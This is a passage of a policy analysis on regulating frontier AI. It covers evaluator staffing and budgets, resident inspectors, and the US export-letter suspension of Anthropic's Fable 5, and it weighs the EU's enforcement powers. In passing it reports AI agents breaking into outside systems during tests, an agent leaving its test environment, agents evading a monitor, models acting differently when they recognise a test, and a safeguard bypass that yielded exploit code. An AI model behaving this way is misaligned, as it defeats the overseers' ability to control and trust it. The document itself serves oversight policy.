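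Limits on failures that people can count are also realistic. The three intrusions that Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs, treated as independent failures, suggest a rate between 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 230,000 runs. The range is wide and applies only to those models and that set-up, but it comes from records instead of guesses. A regulator could set a maximum rate for such intrusions and check whether companies met it. It could also require filters to stop all but 1 in 10,000 of a large, changing collection of known attacks, although meeting that requirement would not reliably show how well the filters would stop attacks that nobody had yet invented.

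For biology, a trial with several hundred volunteers could support a limit on large effects. If the law forbade models that raised the success rate by 40 points or more, the trial with 400 volunteers would have cleared the model in the example, since the estimated increase ranged from 16 to 34 points. That result would cover only the stand-in experiments, and experts would still have to judge how well it applied to a real pathogen. A limit of 5 points would need far larger trials.

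With present evidence, a developer couldn't show that it had met a legal limit on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. The estimates vary too much with their inputs, and no amount of ordinary testing would narrow them enough to verify a limit of 1 in 10,000. Legislators could still set such a number as a goal to guide more detailed rules, as the nuclear commission did.

Perplexity can't show when AI becomes dangerous either, but it might help control the pace of progress. Larsen and colleagues don't need to know which score is dangerous, because they think progress is already too fast for the available safeguards. Someone who agrees could choose almost any limit slightly ahead of today's models. The same is true of the bounds on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act draft. With shared texts, a competent auditor could check whether a company had kept to a limit of 0.70, but nobody can say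 how much safer the world would be than with a limit of 0.65.

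## Whether regulators can judge safety evidence for themselves

Any limit needs someone competent to check it. Suppose a law required the developer in the pathogen example to send its memo to a government agency. The agency would need a biologist to judge whether the harmless experiments were a fair stand-in, and engineers to rerun the test. The engineers would need computing power, a version of the model without its safeguards, and the company's records of earlier tests. If they concluded that the memo was right, the agency would also need enough independence to say so against the wishes of the company or the president. An agency that lacks any of these has to rely on someone else's judgment for part of the answer.

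### The agencies and their staff

The American body closest to this job is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that price $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and leaves nothing for computing power. (IFP counts $15 million in all for 2026, because the centre also had a loan from a government technology fund.)

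The administration wants to spend more on the centre. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* from NIST, its parent institute, requests $16 million and 34 posts on top of a base of $11 million. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the new total at $28 million. That is close to the $26 million IFP thinks a limited centre would need to run basic tests for the worst risks. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million to do everything required of it under the president's AI plan.

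Some legislators agree. At a House hearing in July, Representative Obernolte said the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His bill to establish the centre in law provides $20 million. He had proposed an amendment to raise that to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

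Britain spends far more than the United States. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and early access to leading models. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of government spending to this work, but that comparison is of little use because testing a model costs the same whatever the size of a country's budget.

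The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people in total, and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 110 if all are filled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the policy group Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

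California and New York start with much less. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York has put its Department of Financial Services in charge of its law. Neither law requires the state to employ people who test models. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity, and the state-assigned evaluators in AB 1 would make that urgent.

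The table sets these bodies beside three older American regulators, with round staff figures for 2024, before the federal job cuts of 2025.

| Body | Staff | Power over a company |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Money for fewer than 30 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical | None |
| EU AI Office, two enforcement units | 71 | Can demand information, test models, restrict sales and fine |
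| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | Licenses and closes plants |
| FDA, drug centre | Over 5,000 | Approves and withdraws drugs |
| FAA, aviation safety | Over 7,000 | Certifies and grounds aircraft |

Comparing total staff exaggerates the gap, because the older regulators have far more to oversee. The nuclear commission has about 30 people for each of the country's 94 reactors. If ten companies in the world make models that need similar oversight, the British institute has ten technical staff per company. The commission's staffing is then about three times the institute's on this measure, compared with 28 times in total. But developers replace their models within months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades.

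The mismatch between technical skill and legal power looks more serious. Of the three AI bodies, the British one has the most people who can test a model, but it has no right to demand access to one. The European one has that legal power but fewer evaluators.

### Five developers, one model a month

Suppose five developers each release one model a month, and each model takes ten people six weeks to review. The regulator would have 60 reviews a year, requiring 3,600 person-weeks of work. If each evaluator works 44 weeks a year, allowing for holidays and illness, the regulator would need 82 full-time evaluators. It would need more staff to inspect companies, investigate incidents and write new tests.

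At IFP's price, they would cost $29 million a year, slightly more than CAISI would have for all its work if Congress granted the full request. NIST's plans are much smaller. It expects to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 if it gets the extra money and four if it doesn't.

Releases would also bunch together. On average, seven reviews would be under way at once, occupying 70 people. But if developers released models at random times, more than seven models would need review at once about 40% of the time. The agency could then make companies wait, keep spare staff for busy months, or shorten the reviews, which would probably cause the fewest complaints. A six-week review is already longer than the early access period in the June executive order, which Lawfare's October article on licensing put at no more than 30 days.

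An agency could save work by reviewing only major releases in full. If each developer has four major releases a year, which get the six-week review, and eight minor ones, which ten people check in a week, the total falls to 1,600 person-weeks, or 36 evaluators. But someone has to decide which releases are minor, and the developer knows the most about that, as Boeing did when it presented MCAS as a small addition. The agency would need its own quick test for sorting releases, and would have to fully review a random sample of the minor ones.

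### What evaluators earn

Most of the technical posts in NIST's request pay $143,913 or $169,279. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said at the July hearing that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector. IFP budgets salaries of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and thinks team leaders would need more.

Yet higher pay would be cheap by federal standards. Giving each of the 82 evaluators an extra $300,000 would cost about $25 million a year, less than a third of the price of the F-35 fighter that IFP uses for comparison. The main obstacle is the government's pay rules, which Congress has relaxed before. Bank regulators and the SEC have their own pay scales, and since 2016 the FDA has been able to pay some scientists well above the usual limit. IFP notes that NIST already has authority to exceed the limit for a few senior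 people.

Salary isn't the only thing that attracts staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. But the office had hired researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. Hiring from the British institute shows that governments are partly recruiting from each other, a problem that one government's pay rise can't solve.

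Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty". This suits AI, where someone who left a laboratory three years ago may know little about current training methods. It also means that evaluators may be judging a future employer, and even an honest evaluator may hesitate to state a finding in its harshest form. A two-year ban on joining a company they have examined would reduce the temptation, but would also deter some of the people the agency most wants. Permanent staff on special pay avoid this conflict but are more likely to fall behind technically. A mixture of the two seems sensible, with permanent staff signing the conclusions.

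### Computing power

Low-budget tests can make a model look safer than it is. The UK institute warned in July that developers and policymakers who test a model cheaply risk underestimating what it can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Suppose one attempt at a long hacking task costs $500 in computing power. An agency that gives each model 100 such tasks and ten attempts at each would spend $500,000 per model, or $30 million a year for the 60 models in the example. IFP budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, which comes to just under $6 million even for its fully equipped centre. That would pay for about a fifth of these tests. The agency could drop tasks or allow fewer attempts, but either choice would make it more likely to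 miss a dangerous ability.

The British institute has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, so it can run large tests on models whose weights it holds. But most leading developers keep their weights private, so outsiders have to run those models on the developers' own machines. Developers could supply that computing power free of charge. If they did so voluntarily, an agency that needed more would have to ask the company it was investigating, perhaps just as its results became alarming. A law could prevent this by requiring each developer to provide a fixed amount of computing power for official tests.

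### Getting inside the company

Testing the finished model can't reveal everything a regulator would want to know. Last summer Anthropic found the intrusions in its records of old test runs, and an official who only questioned the released model would never have seen them.

Under voluntary testing agreements, such as those the British and American bodies have with developers, companies let officials try a model before release. Companies share confidential details because they trust the testers and expect to learn something. But the companies can also decide which version to send, how much time to allow for testing, and whether to continue the next year. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives the Commission a right to demand information and access, backed by fines. According to a recruitment notice from EU Careers (2026), the Commission plans to use that right by having new technology specialists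 build and run tests and join the teams that investigate breaches, so people who understand the results will help decide what to do about them.

Developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

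An evaluation on these terms is much better than a press release from the company's own safety team. An evaluator who can read internal messages and logs can check whether staff followed the safety framework, which no outside test can establish. But each company chose its evaluators, and OpenAI also had to agree to what they would examine. If a company blacks out the method that agents used to evade a monitor, readers of the report can't tell whether it did so to prevent copying or to avoid embarrassment. Sending the full report to a public authority would solve this if the authority had staff who could understand it.

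Resident government inspectors are the compulsory version. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every American nuclear plant, with free access to the site and its records. Placing two at each of the five developers would take ten people. They couldn't review 60 models a year, but they would already know each company's systems when the reviewers arrived. If that cut each review from six weeks to four, the agency would need 27 fewer reviewers.

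Inspectors stationed at a company can still miss serious problems, and they can become too deferential to it. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades made in London while some 65 federal examiners worked at the bank. Its routine reports to them had left out data on the portfolio. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve had asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too readily to the banks and hesitated to speak up. The nuclear commission tries to prevent such deference by moving inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. An AI agency would have to move them much sooner, because most frontier developers have been selling models for less than seven years. With only five companies to rotate among, it would soon run out of ones its inspectors didn't already know.

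Even complete access to a system may not be enough for regulators to judge its safety. Rost separates systems that are hard to judge because a company keeps them secret from systems that are hard to judge in themselves. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is hard to judge because it is secret. It does little better than untrained volunteers, and a statistician who could see the formula could assess it. FDA reviewers can still assess most of the roughly 1,250 AI medical devices they have authorized, which are mainly narrow tools for reading scans. A frontier model is hard to judge in itself because it may behave differently when it recognises a test, and an examiner can't tell from its weights and training logs when that has happened. More staff and money would help more with secrecy than with this second difficulty. But the developer's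 own experts face it too, so it is a weak reason to leave the judgement to them.

### Pressure from the White House

An agency with good evaluators can still fail if someone stops them from reporting what they find. CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly this year. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

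The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. Interest in the centre's work extends to the president's own party. In June the Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote in *CAISI Letter* that the country's capacity to evaluate and monitor frontier AI would only become more critical.

In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. The account is consistent with an earlier story by The Information. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed that story, which said three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross,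 the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before.

Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Testing is more useful when the White House listens to the testers, and the cyber director has good reason to want their results quickly. No one has produced evidence that an official changed a finding, but the reports are no longer public, so outsiders couldn't tell if one had.

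Formal protection has also weakened. The Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in the summer, according to *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026). The change arose from a dispute over census research, not AI, but the policy covered the whole department, including the centre.

The centre would have a conflict of interest even with the ban in place. NIST's budget request says the new money will help it speed up the adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A body with that task will find it awkward to announce that a leading American model is unsafe. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation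 to a separate agency. In 1996 it also removed the FAA's duty to promote air travel. Britain has a milder form of this problem because its institute belongs to a ministry that also wants the AI industry to grow.

Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department would take an act of Congress, and presidents can put pressure on independent agencies too. Requiring evaluators to publish each evaluation within a fixed time, with only dangerous details removed, would be simpler and would make interference harder to hide, whichever department they worked for.

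### What companies send to regulators

Companies can also influence an agency through the information they supply. When American agencies consider a rule, they invite written comments and must take them into account. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that officials come to see the problem as the companies do.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, then compared comments of equal length. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times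 the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

The study gives little support to the idea that companies capture AI regulators through comments alone. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Organisations of several kinds did so, and 38 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues think the shortage of evidence is inconsistent with companies' calls for evidence-based policy, and suspect that those calls may partly be a way to delay rules.

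Many trade associations represent companies that are also counted individually. The associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did, which suggests that companies leave the formal argument to them. If so, counting the two groups separately makes industry look less well prepared than it is.

Citations are also a poor measure of influence. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Industry also has advantages in lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. A frontier developer has little need to cite anything when its own test results are the main evidence. The companies in the White House accord discuss standards with officials at regular meetings, which produce no comments to count. The study is therefore good evidence against one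 route to capture, but it doesn't test the more likely ones.

### Who should pay

If the Treasury won't pay for evaluators, AI companies could fund them through fees. American nuclear operators cover nearly all of their regulator's budget this way. Drug makers' fees pay for much of the FDA's work on medicines, and in fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with new clinical data was about $4.7 million. IFP's fully equipped centre would cost five developers $17 million each, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Setting the fee as a share of revenue would keep it low for small developers.

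An agency that lives on fees may start to treat the companies as customers. Much of the risk depends on how the law sets the fee. Congress renews the FDA's drug fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review applications. This lets the companies ask for faster reviews in return for the fees. They would have less to bargain with if a statute fixed the fee permanently and attached no deadlines. Fees could also protect evaluators from the White House, but only if Congress let the agency spend the money without new approval each year.

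IFP also supports a foundation through which companies and charities could help pay for NIST's work, including fellowships and joint projects, but it would leave the centre's core work to public funding. That limit is important because a company that dislikes a report can stop donating, but couldn't stop paying a compulsory fee. Donations from the companies under examination shouldn't pay for the examiners, even if the donors never comment on the results.

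Accredited private auditors would bring in more people without changing federal pay rules, but they would have the same reason to be lenient as the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. The government can limit this by repeating some of their reviews. Suppose auditors carry out all 60 reviews and the agency repeats ten, chosen at random. The agency's share would take 600 person-weeks, or 14 evaluators instead of 82. If one auditor wrongly passed five dangerous models in a year, the agency would have about a 60% chance of rechecking at least one. If auditors would lose their licence when caught wrongly passing a model, few would take that chance for one client's fees.

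The recheck works only if the agency's evaluators are at least as good as the auditors and have the same access to the model and the company's records. The agency would also need to keep the auditors from learning in advance which reviews it would repeat. At IFP's price, fourteen people would cost $4.9 million, about half of what CAISI already receives. The computing power to test ten models, as in the earlier example, would cost another $5 million and use up the rest.

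## Whether regulators can act on the evidence in time

Even an agency with excellent evaluators can only write reports unless the law gives it some power over the developer.

### From asking questions to ordering a withdrawal

In the pathogen example, the mildest useful power would let an agency demand the memo and the test records behind it. A somewhat stronger one would let it order corrections, such as a better filter and a new test, and might let it fine a developer that refused. Still stronger powers would let it restrict the release, perhaps to a list of approved laboratories, or order the company to withdraw a model that people already use. Legislators usually attach more procedure to the stronger powers because a mistake would do the developer more harm.

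The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models include requests for information, evaluations, corrective measures, limits on availability and sanctions, according to Nemko Digital. Officials can also question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The AI Act words several of the stronger measures, including withdrawal, as requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one.

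| Power | European Commission | US federal government | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | No general power; companies volunteer it | Frameworks and incident reports |
| Order corrections | Yes | No general power | No |
| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only for breaking other laws, such as export controls | Up to $1 million per violation, through the courts |
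| Restrict release | Yes | Through export licences, on disputed authority | No |
| Order withdrawal | Yes | Through export licences, on disputed authority | No |

Britain has no such powers designed for AI models. Chinese regulators review services before release and can also order corrections or suspend a service.

### How Washington took two models off the market

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model, but Trump thought that would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which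 models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The test covers only cyber abilities, so the pathogen model could fall outside the scheme. The order also states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Officials learned of this and asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, says the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

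At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. These letters take effect at once and need no public consultation. Officials had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and didn't have to.

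On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available to the public again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

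Before Fable was back, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported. The Commerce Department's testing centre ran more tests, and OpenAI made what Altman called "many changes". OpenAI then released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

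### What outsiders and the company could check

The government published neither its letter to Anthropic nor its reasons. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the bypass.

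Most of what the public knows about the technical facts therefore comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in playing them down. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to the testing centre, which has stopped publishing its evaluations.

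Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why the models needed to be withdrawn, although officials had to decide within three days of the release and could reasonably have expected worse bypasses after one was found so soon.

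Anthropic could have applied for a licence, negotiated or sued, and it chose to negotiate. Suing was unattractive because the export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

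Nobody has settled whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export law. The House passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, but thinks a ban this broad could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

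### Licensing without a licence

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and has kept it private. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

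Some people who aren't the president's opponents share this complaint. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, who had predicted an involuntary approval regime when Trump signed the order, thought by 26 June that events had confirmed it. Officials' statements also support the argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

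After reports that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). This is correct as a description of the law. A developer could release its next model tomorrow without telling anyone in Washington. But after watching a rival lose its two best models for more than two weeks, it will probably ask first.

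The practice still lacks much of what makes a licence useful. With an ordinary licence, applicants can read the criteria and know that their competitors must meet the same ones, and the public knows that somebody examined every product. Under this practice, a developer that declines to take part may leave a gap in coverage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this version "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

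Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out a bad motive. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the dispute over military uses of its model, and a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. Some people suspected that the June letter continued the feud, but the administration's allies denied this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested that the department could end the speculation by describing the threat and saying whether other models had the same weakness.

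### Brussels asks for documents

Until August, the Commission could only ask for cooperation. IAPP reported that when Anthropic was slow to give EU institutions access to Mythos in the spring, a spokesperson could only promise that the Commission would get access, if needed, once its powers began. Those powers began on 2 August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Euronext reported that both companies had told the Commission beforehand.

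OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone out to developers of the most advanced models. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

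The companies' best defence may be that both incidents happened during tests, since the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who answers that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves a controlled environment.

The Act's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which sounds like it could describe an agent loose on the internet. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial meant to gather data, and an accidental escape fits that definition badly. The Commission has a better argument under the duty of developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, because that duty expressly includes risks from development. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described the possible case similarly,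 as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the exemption applies, the Commission could fine a company for poor risk documents about a released chatbot but might be unable to act when an unreleased agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Even if it doesn't apply, a court may take years to confirm that. The Commission must hear a company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. The Commission fined Google under competition law in 2017 over its shopping service, more than six years after opening the case, and the last appeal ended in 2024.

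### Months of procedure, monthly models

The table counts days between events. OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Fable 5's release to the order against it | 3 |
| That order to Fable's return | 19 |
| GPT-5.6's preview to its general release | 13 |
| Voluntary US access before release | Up to 30 |
| OpenAI's disclosure to Virkkunen's announcement of formal EU requests | 80 |
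| OpenAI's disclosure to a formal EU investigation | More than 136; none open by 4 December |

A developer that releases one model a month, as in the earlier staffing example, would have released four more in those 136 days. That pace is plausible for the industry as a whole. Between 9 June and 9 July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI all released new or updated models, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

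Speed matters much more for some regulatory powers than for others. A fine can deter companies even if it comes two years late, as long as they expect it. The Commission is also asking about practices that carry over from one model to the next, such as how a developer seals its test environments. But an order to withdraw a model after 136 days would come when most customers had already stopped using it. If people had downloaded the model's weights, the order would not affect their copies.

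The Commerce Department acted quickly because it skipped nearly all the steps that take time, including writing up the evidence and getting a second opinion from another department. The technical review that would normally come first took up part of the following 19 days.

### What should allow a government to block a model?

Anthropic responded to the June order by saying that government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The draft bill that leaked in October was Anthropic's version of such a statute.

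According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department try to stop a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of losses above $1 billion or of more than 50 people being killed or badly hurt. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge.

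The pathogen model shows how hard this trigger is to apply. It carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion outbreak. That damage would be 10,000 times the draft's $1 billion threshold, and even the expected harm equals the threshold. But nobody is known to be planning an attack, so the developer's lawyers would argue that the harm isn't imminent, and a judge might well agree. The draft specifies precisely how large the harm must be, but not how likely or how soon. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also required an imminent catastrophic risk, so this difficulty isn't unique to Anthropic.

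The reporting rule adds delay. If an assessment takes six weeks and the evaluators see the danger in the first week, they could wait more than five weeks before telling the department.

Critics objected most to the court procedure. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for safe models. States could not suspend a model over catastrophic risks, and other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend one.

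Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. That may be true, but the fear is understandable in a company that had just lost two products because of an unexplained letter. A court that had to defer to the department would have given Anthropic little protection in June. Under the draft, officials would have had to show a judge that the technique threatened 50 lives or $1 billion, even though weaker models could match it, and they would probably have lost.

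Anthropic's own defence was narrower. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

A better trigger would be something a judge can establish quickly. Legislators could name events in advance, such as a model leaving its test environment, or untrained volunteers beating the search-engine group by 40 percentage points. The hearing would then be about whether the event happened. This would make it harder for officials to single out a company they disliked, and for developers to argue about the word "imminent". Such a list would miss dangers nobody had thought of, so an agency would need the power to add to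 it by public rule, which Anthropic's draft would not allow.

### Block first or hear the company first?

Suspending a model before a hearing can do great damage if the agency is wrong, but waiting for the hearing can leave a dangerous model on sale. Suppose a dangerous model does an average of $100 million of harm a day, keeping a safe one off the market costs $20 million a day, and a court takes 20 days and always rules correctly. If three in ten of the models the agency wants to suspend are dangerous, leaving them all on sale until the ruling costs an average of $600 million per case, while suspending them all costs $280 million, so it is better to suspend first even though the agency is usually wrong. If only one in ten is dangerous, the averages are $200 million and $360 million, and the hearing should come first.

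The two approaches cost the same when the agency is right one time in six. An agency that acts on grudges or rumours will be right less often than that, which is one reason safeguards against arbitrary orders also help the public. A faster court helps in either case, since taking five days instead of 20 cuts each of those costs by three-quarters.

American aviation law already combines immediate action with prompt review. When the FAA suspends an operator's certificate in an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The operator then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must answer within five days. It has 60 days to decide the full appeal. A similar rule would have let Commerce switch off Fable on 12 June and required the department to defend the decision before the end of the month.

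Several other safeguards would have made arbitrary action harder in June. If the department had been required to give written reasons, with any secret details going to a judge with security clearance, Anthropic could have answered those reasons. If it had been required to treat similar models alike, it would have had to test Amazon's technique on rival models, and then either restrict those too or drop the order. With an automatic expiry date, the ban would have ended unless officials renewed it. Conner also wants Congress to be able to override such orders.

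Constitutional law may require some of this anyway. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) is unsure whether model weights are speech, but thinks any licensing scheme for them should include free-speech protections. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case, and let them block a film only briefly in the meantime.

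None of these protections helps an agency that learns of a danger too late, so the law also has to give evaluators the model before its release and make developers report incidents within days. It has to specify what happens when the time for review runs out, too. The Brennan Center points out that nobody knows what would follow if the 30 days in the executive order ended with the tests unfinished. Under the 1938 drug law, thalidomide would have gone on sale after 60 days if Frances Kelsey had not kept objecting. Under the MONITOR Act, a model could not be released until it was approved. The SAFE AI Act draft provides for emergency orders.
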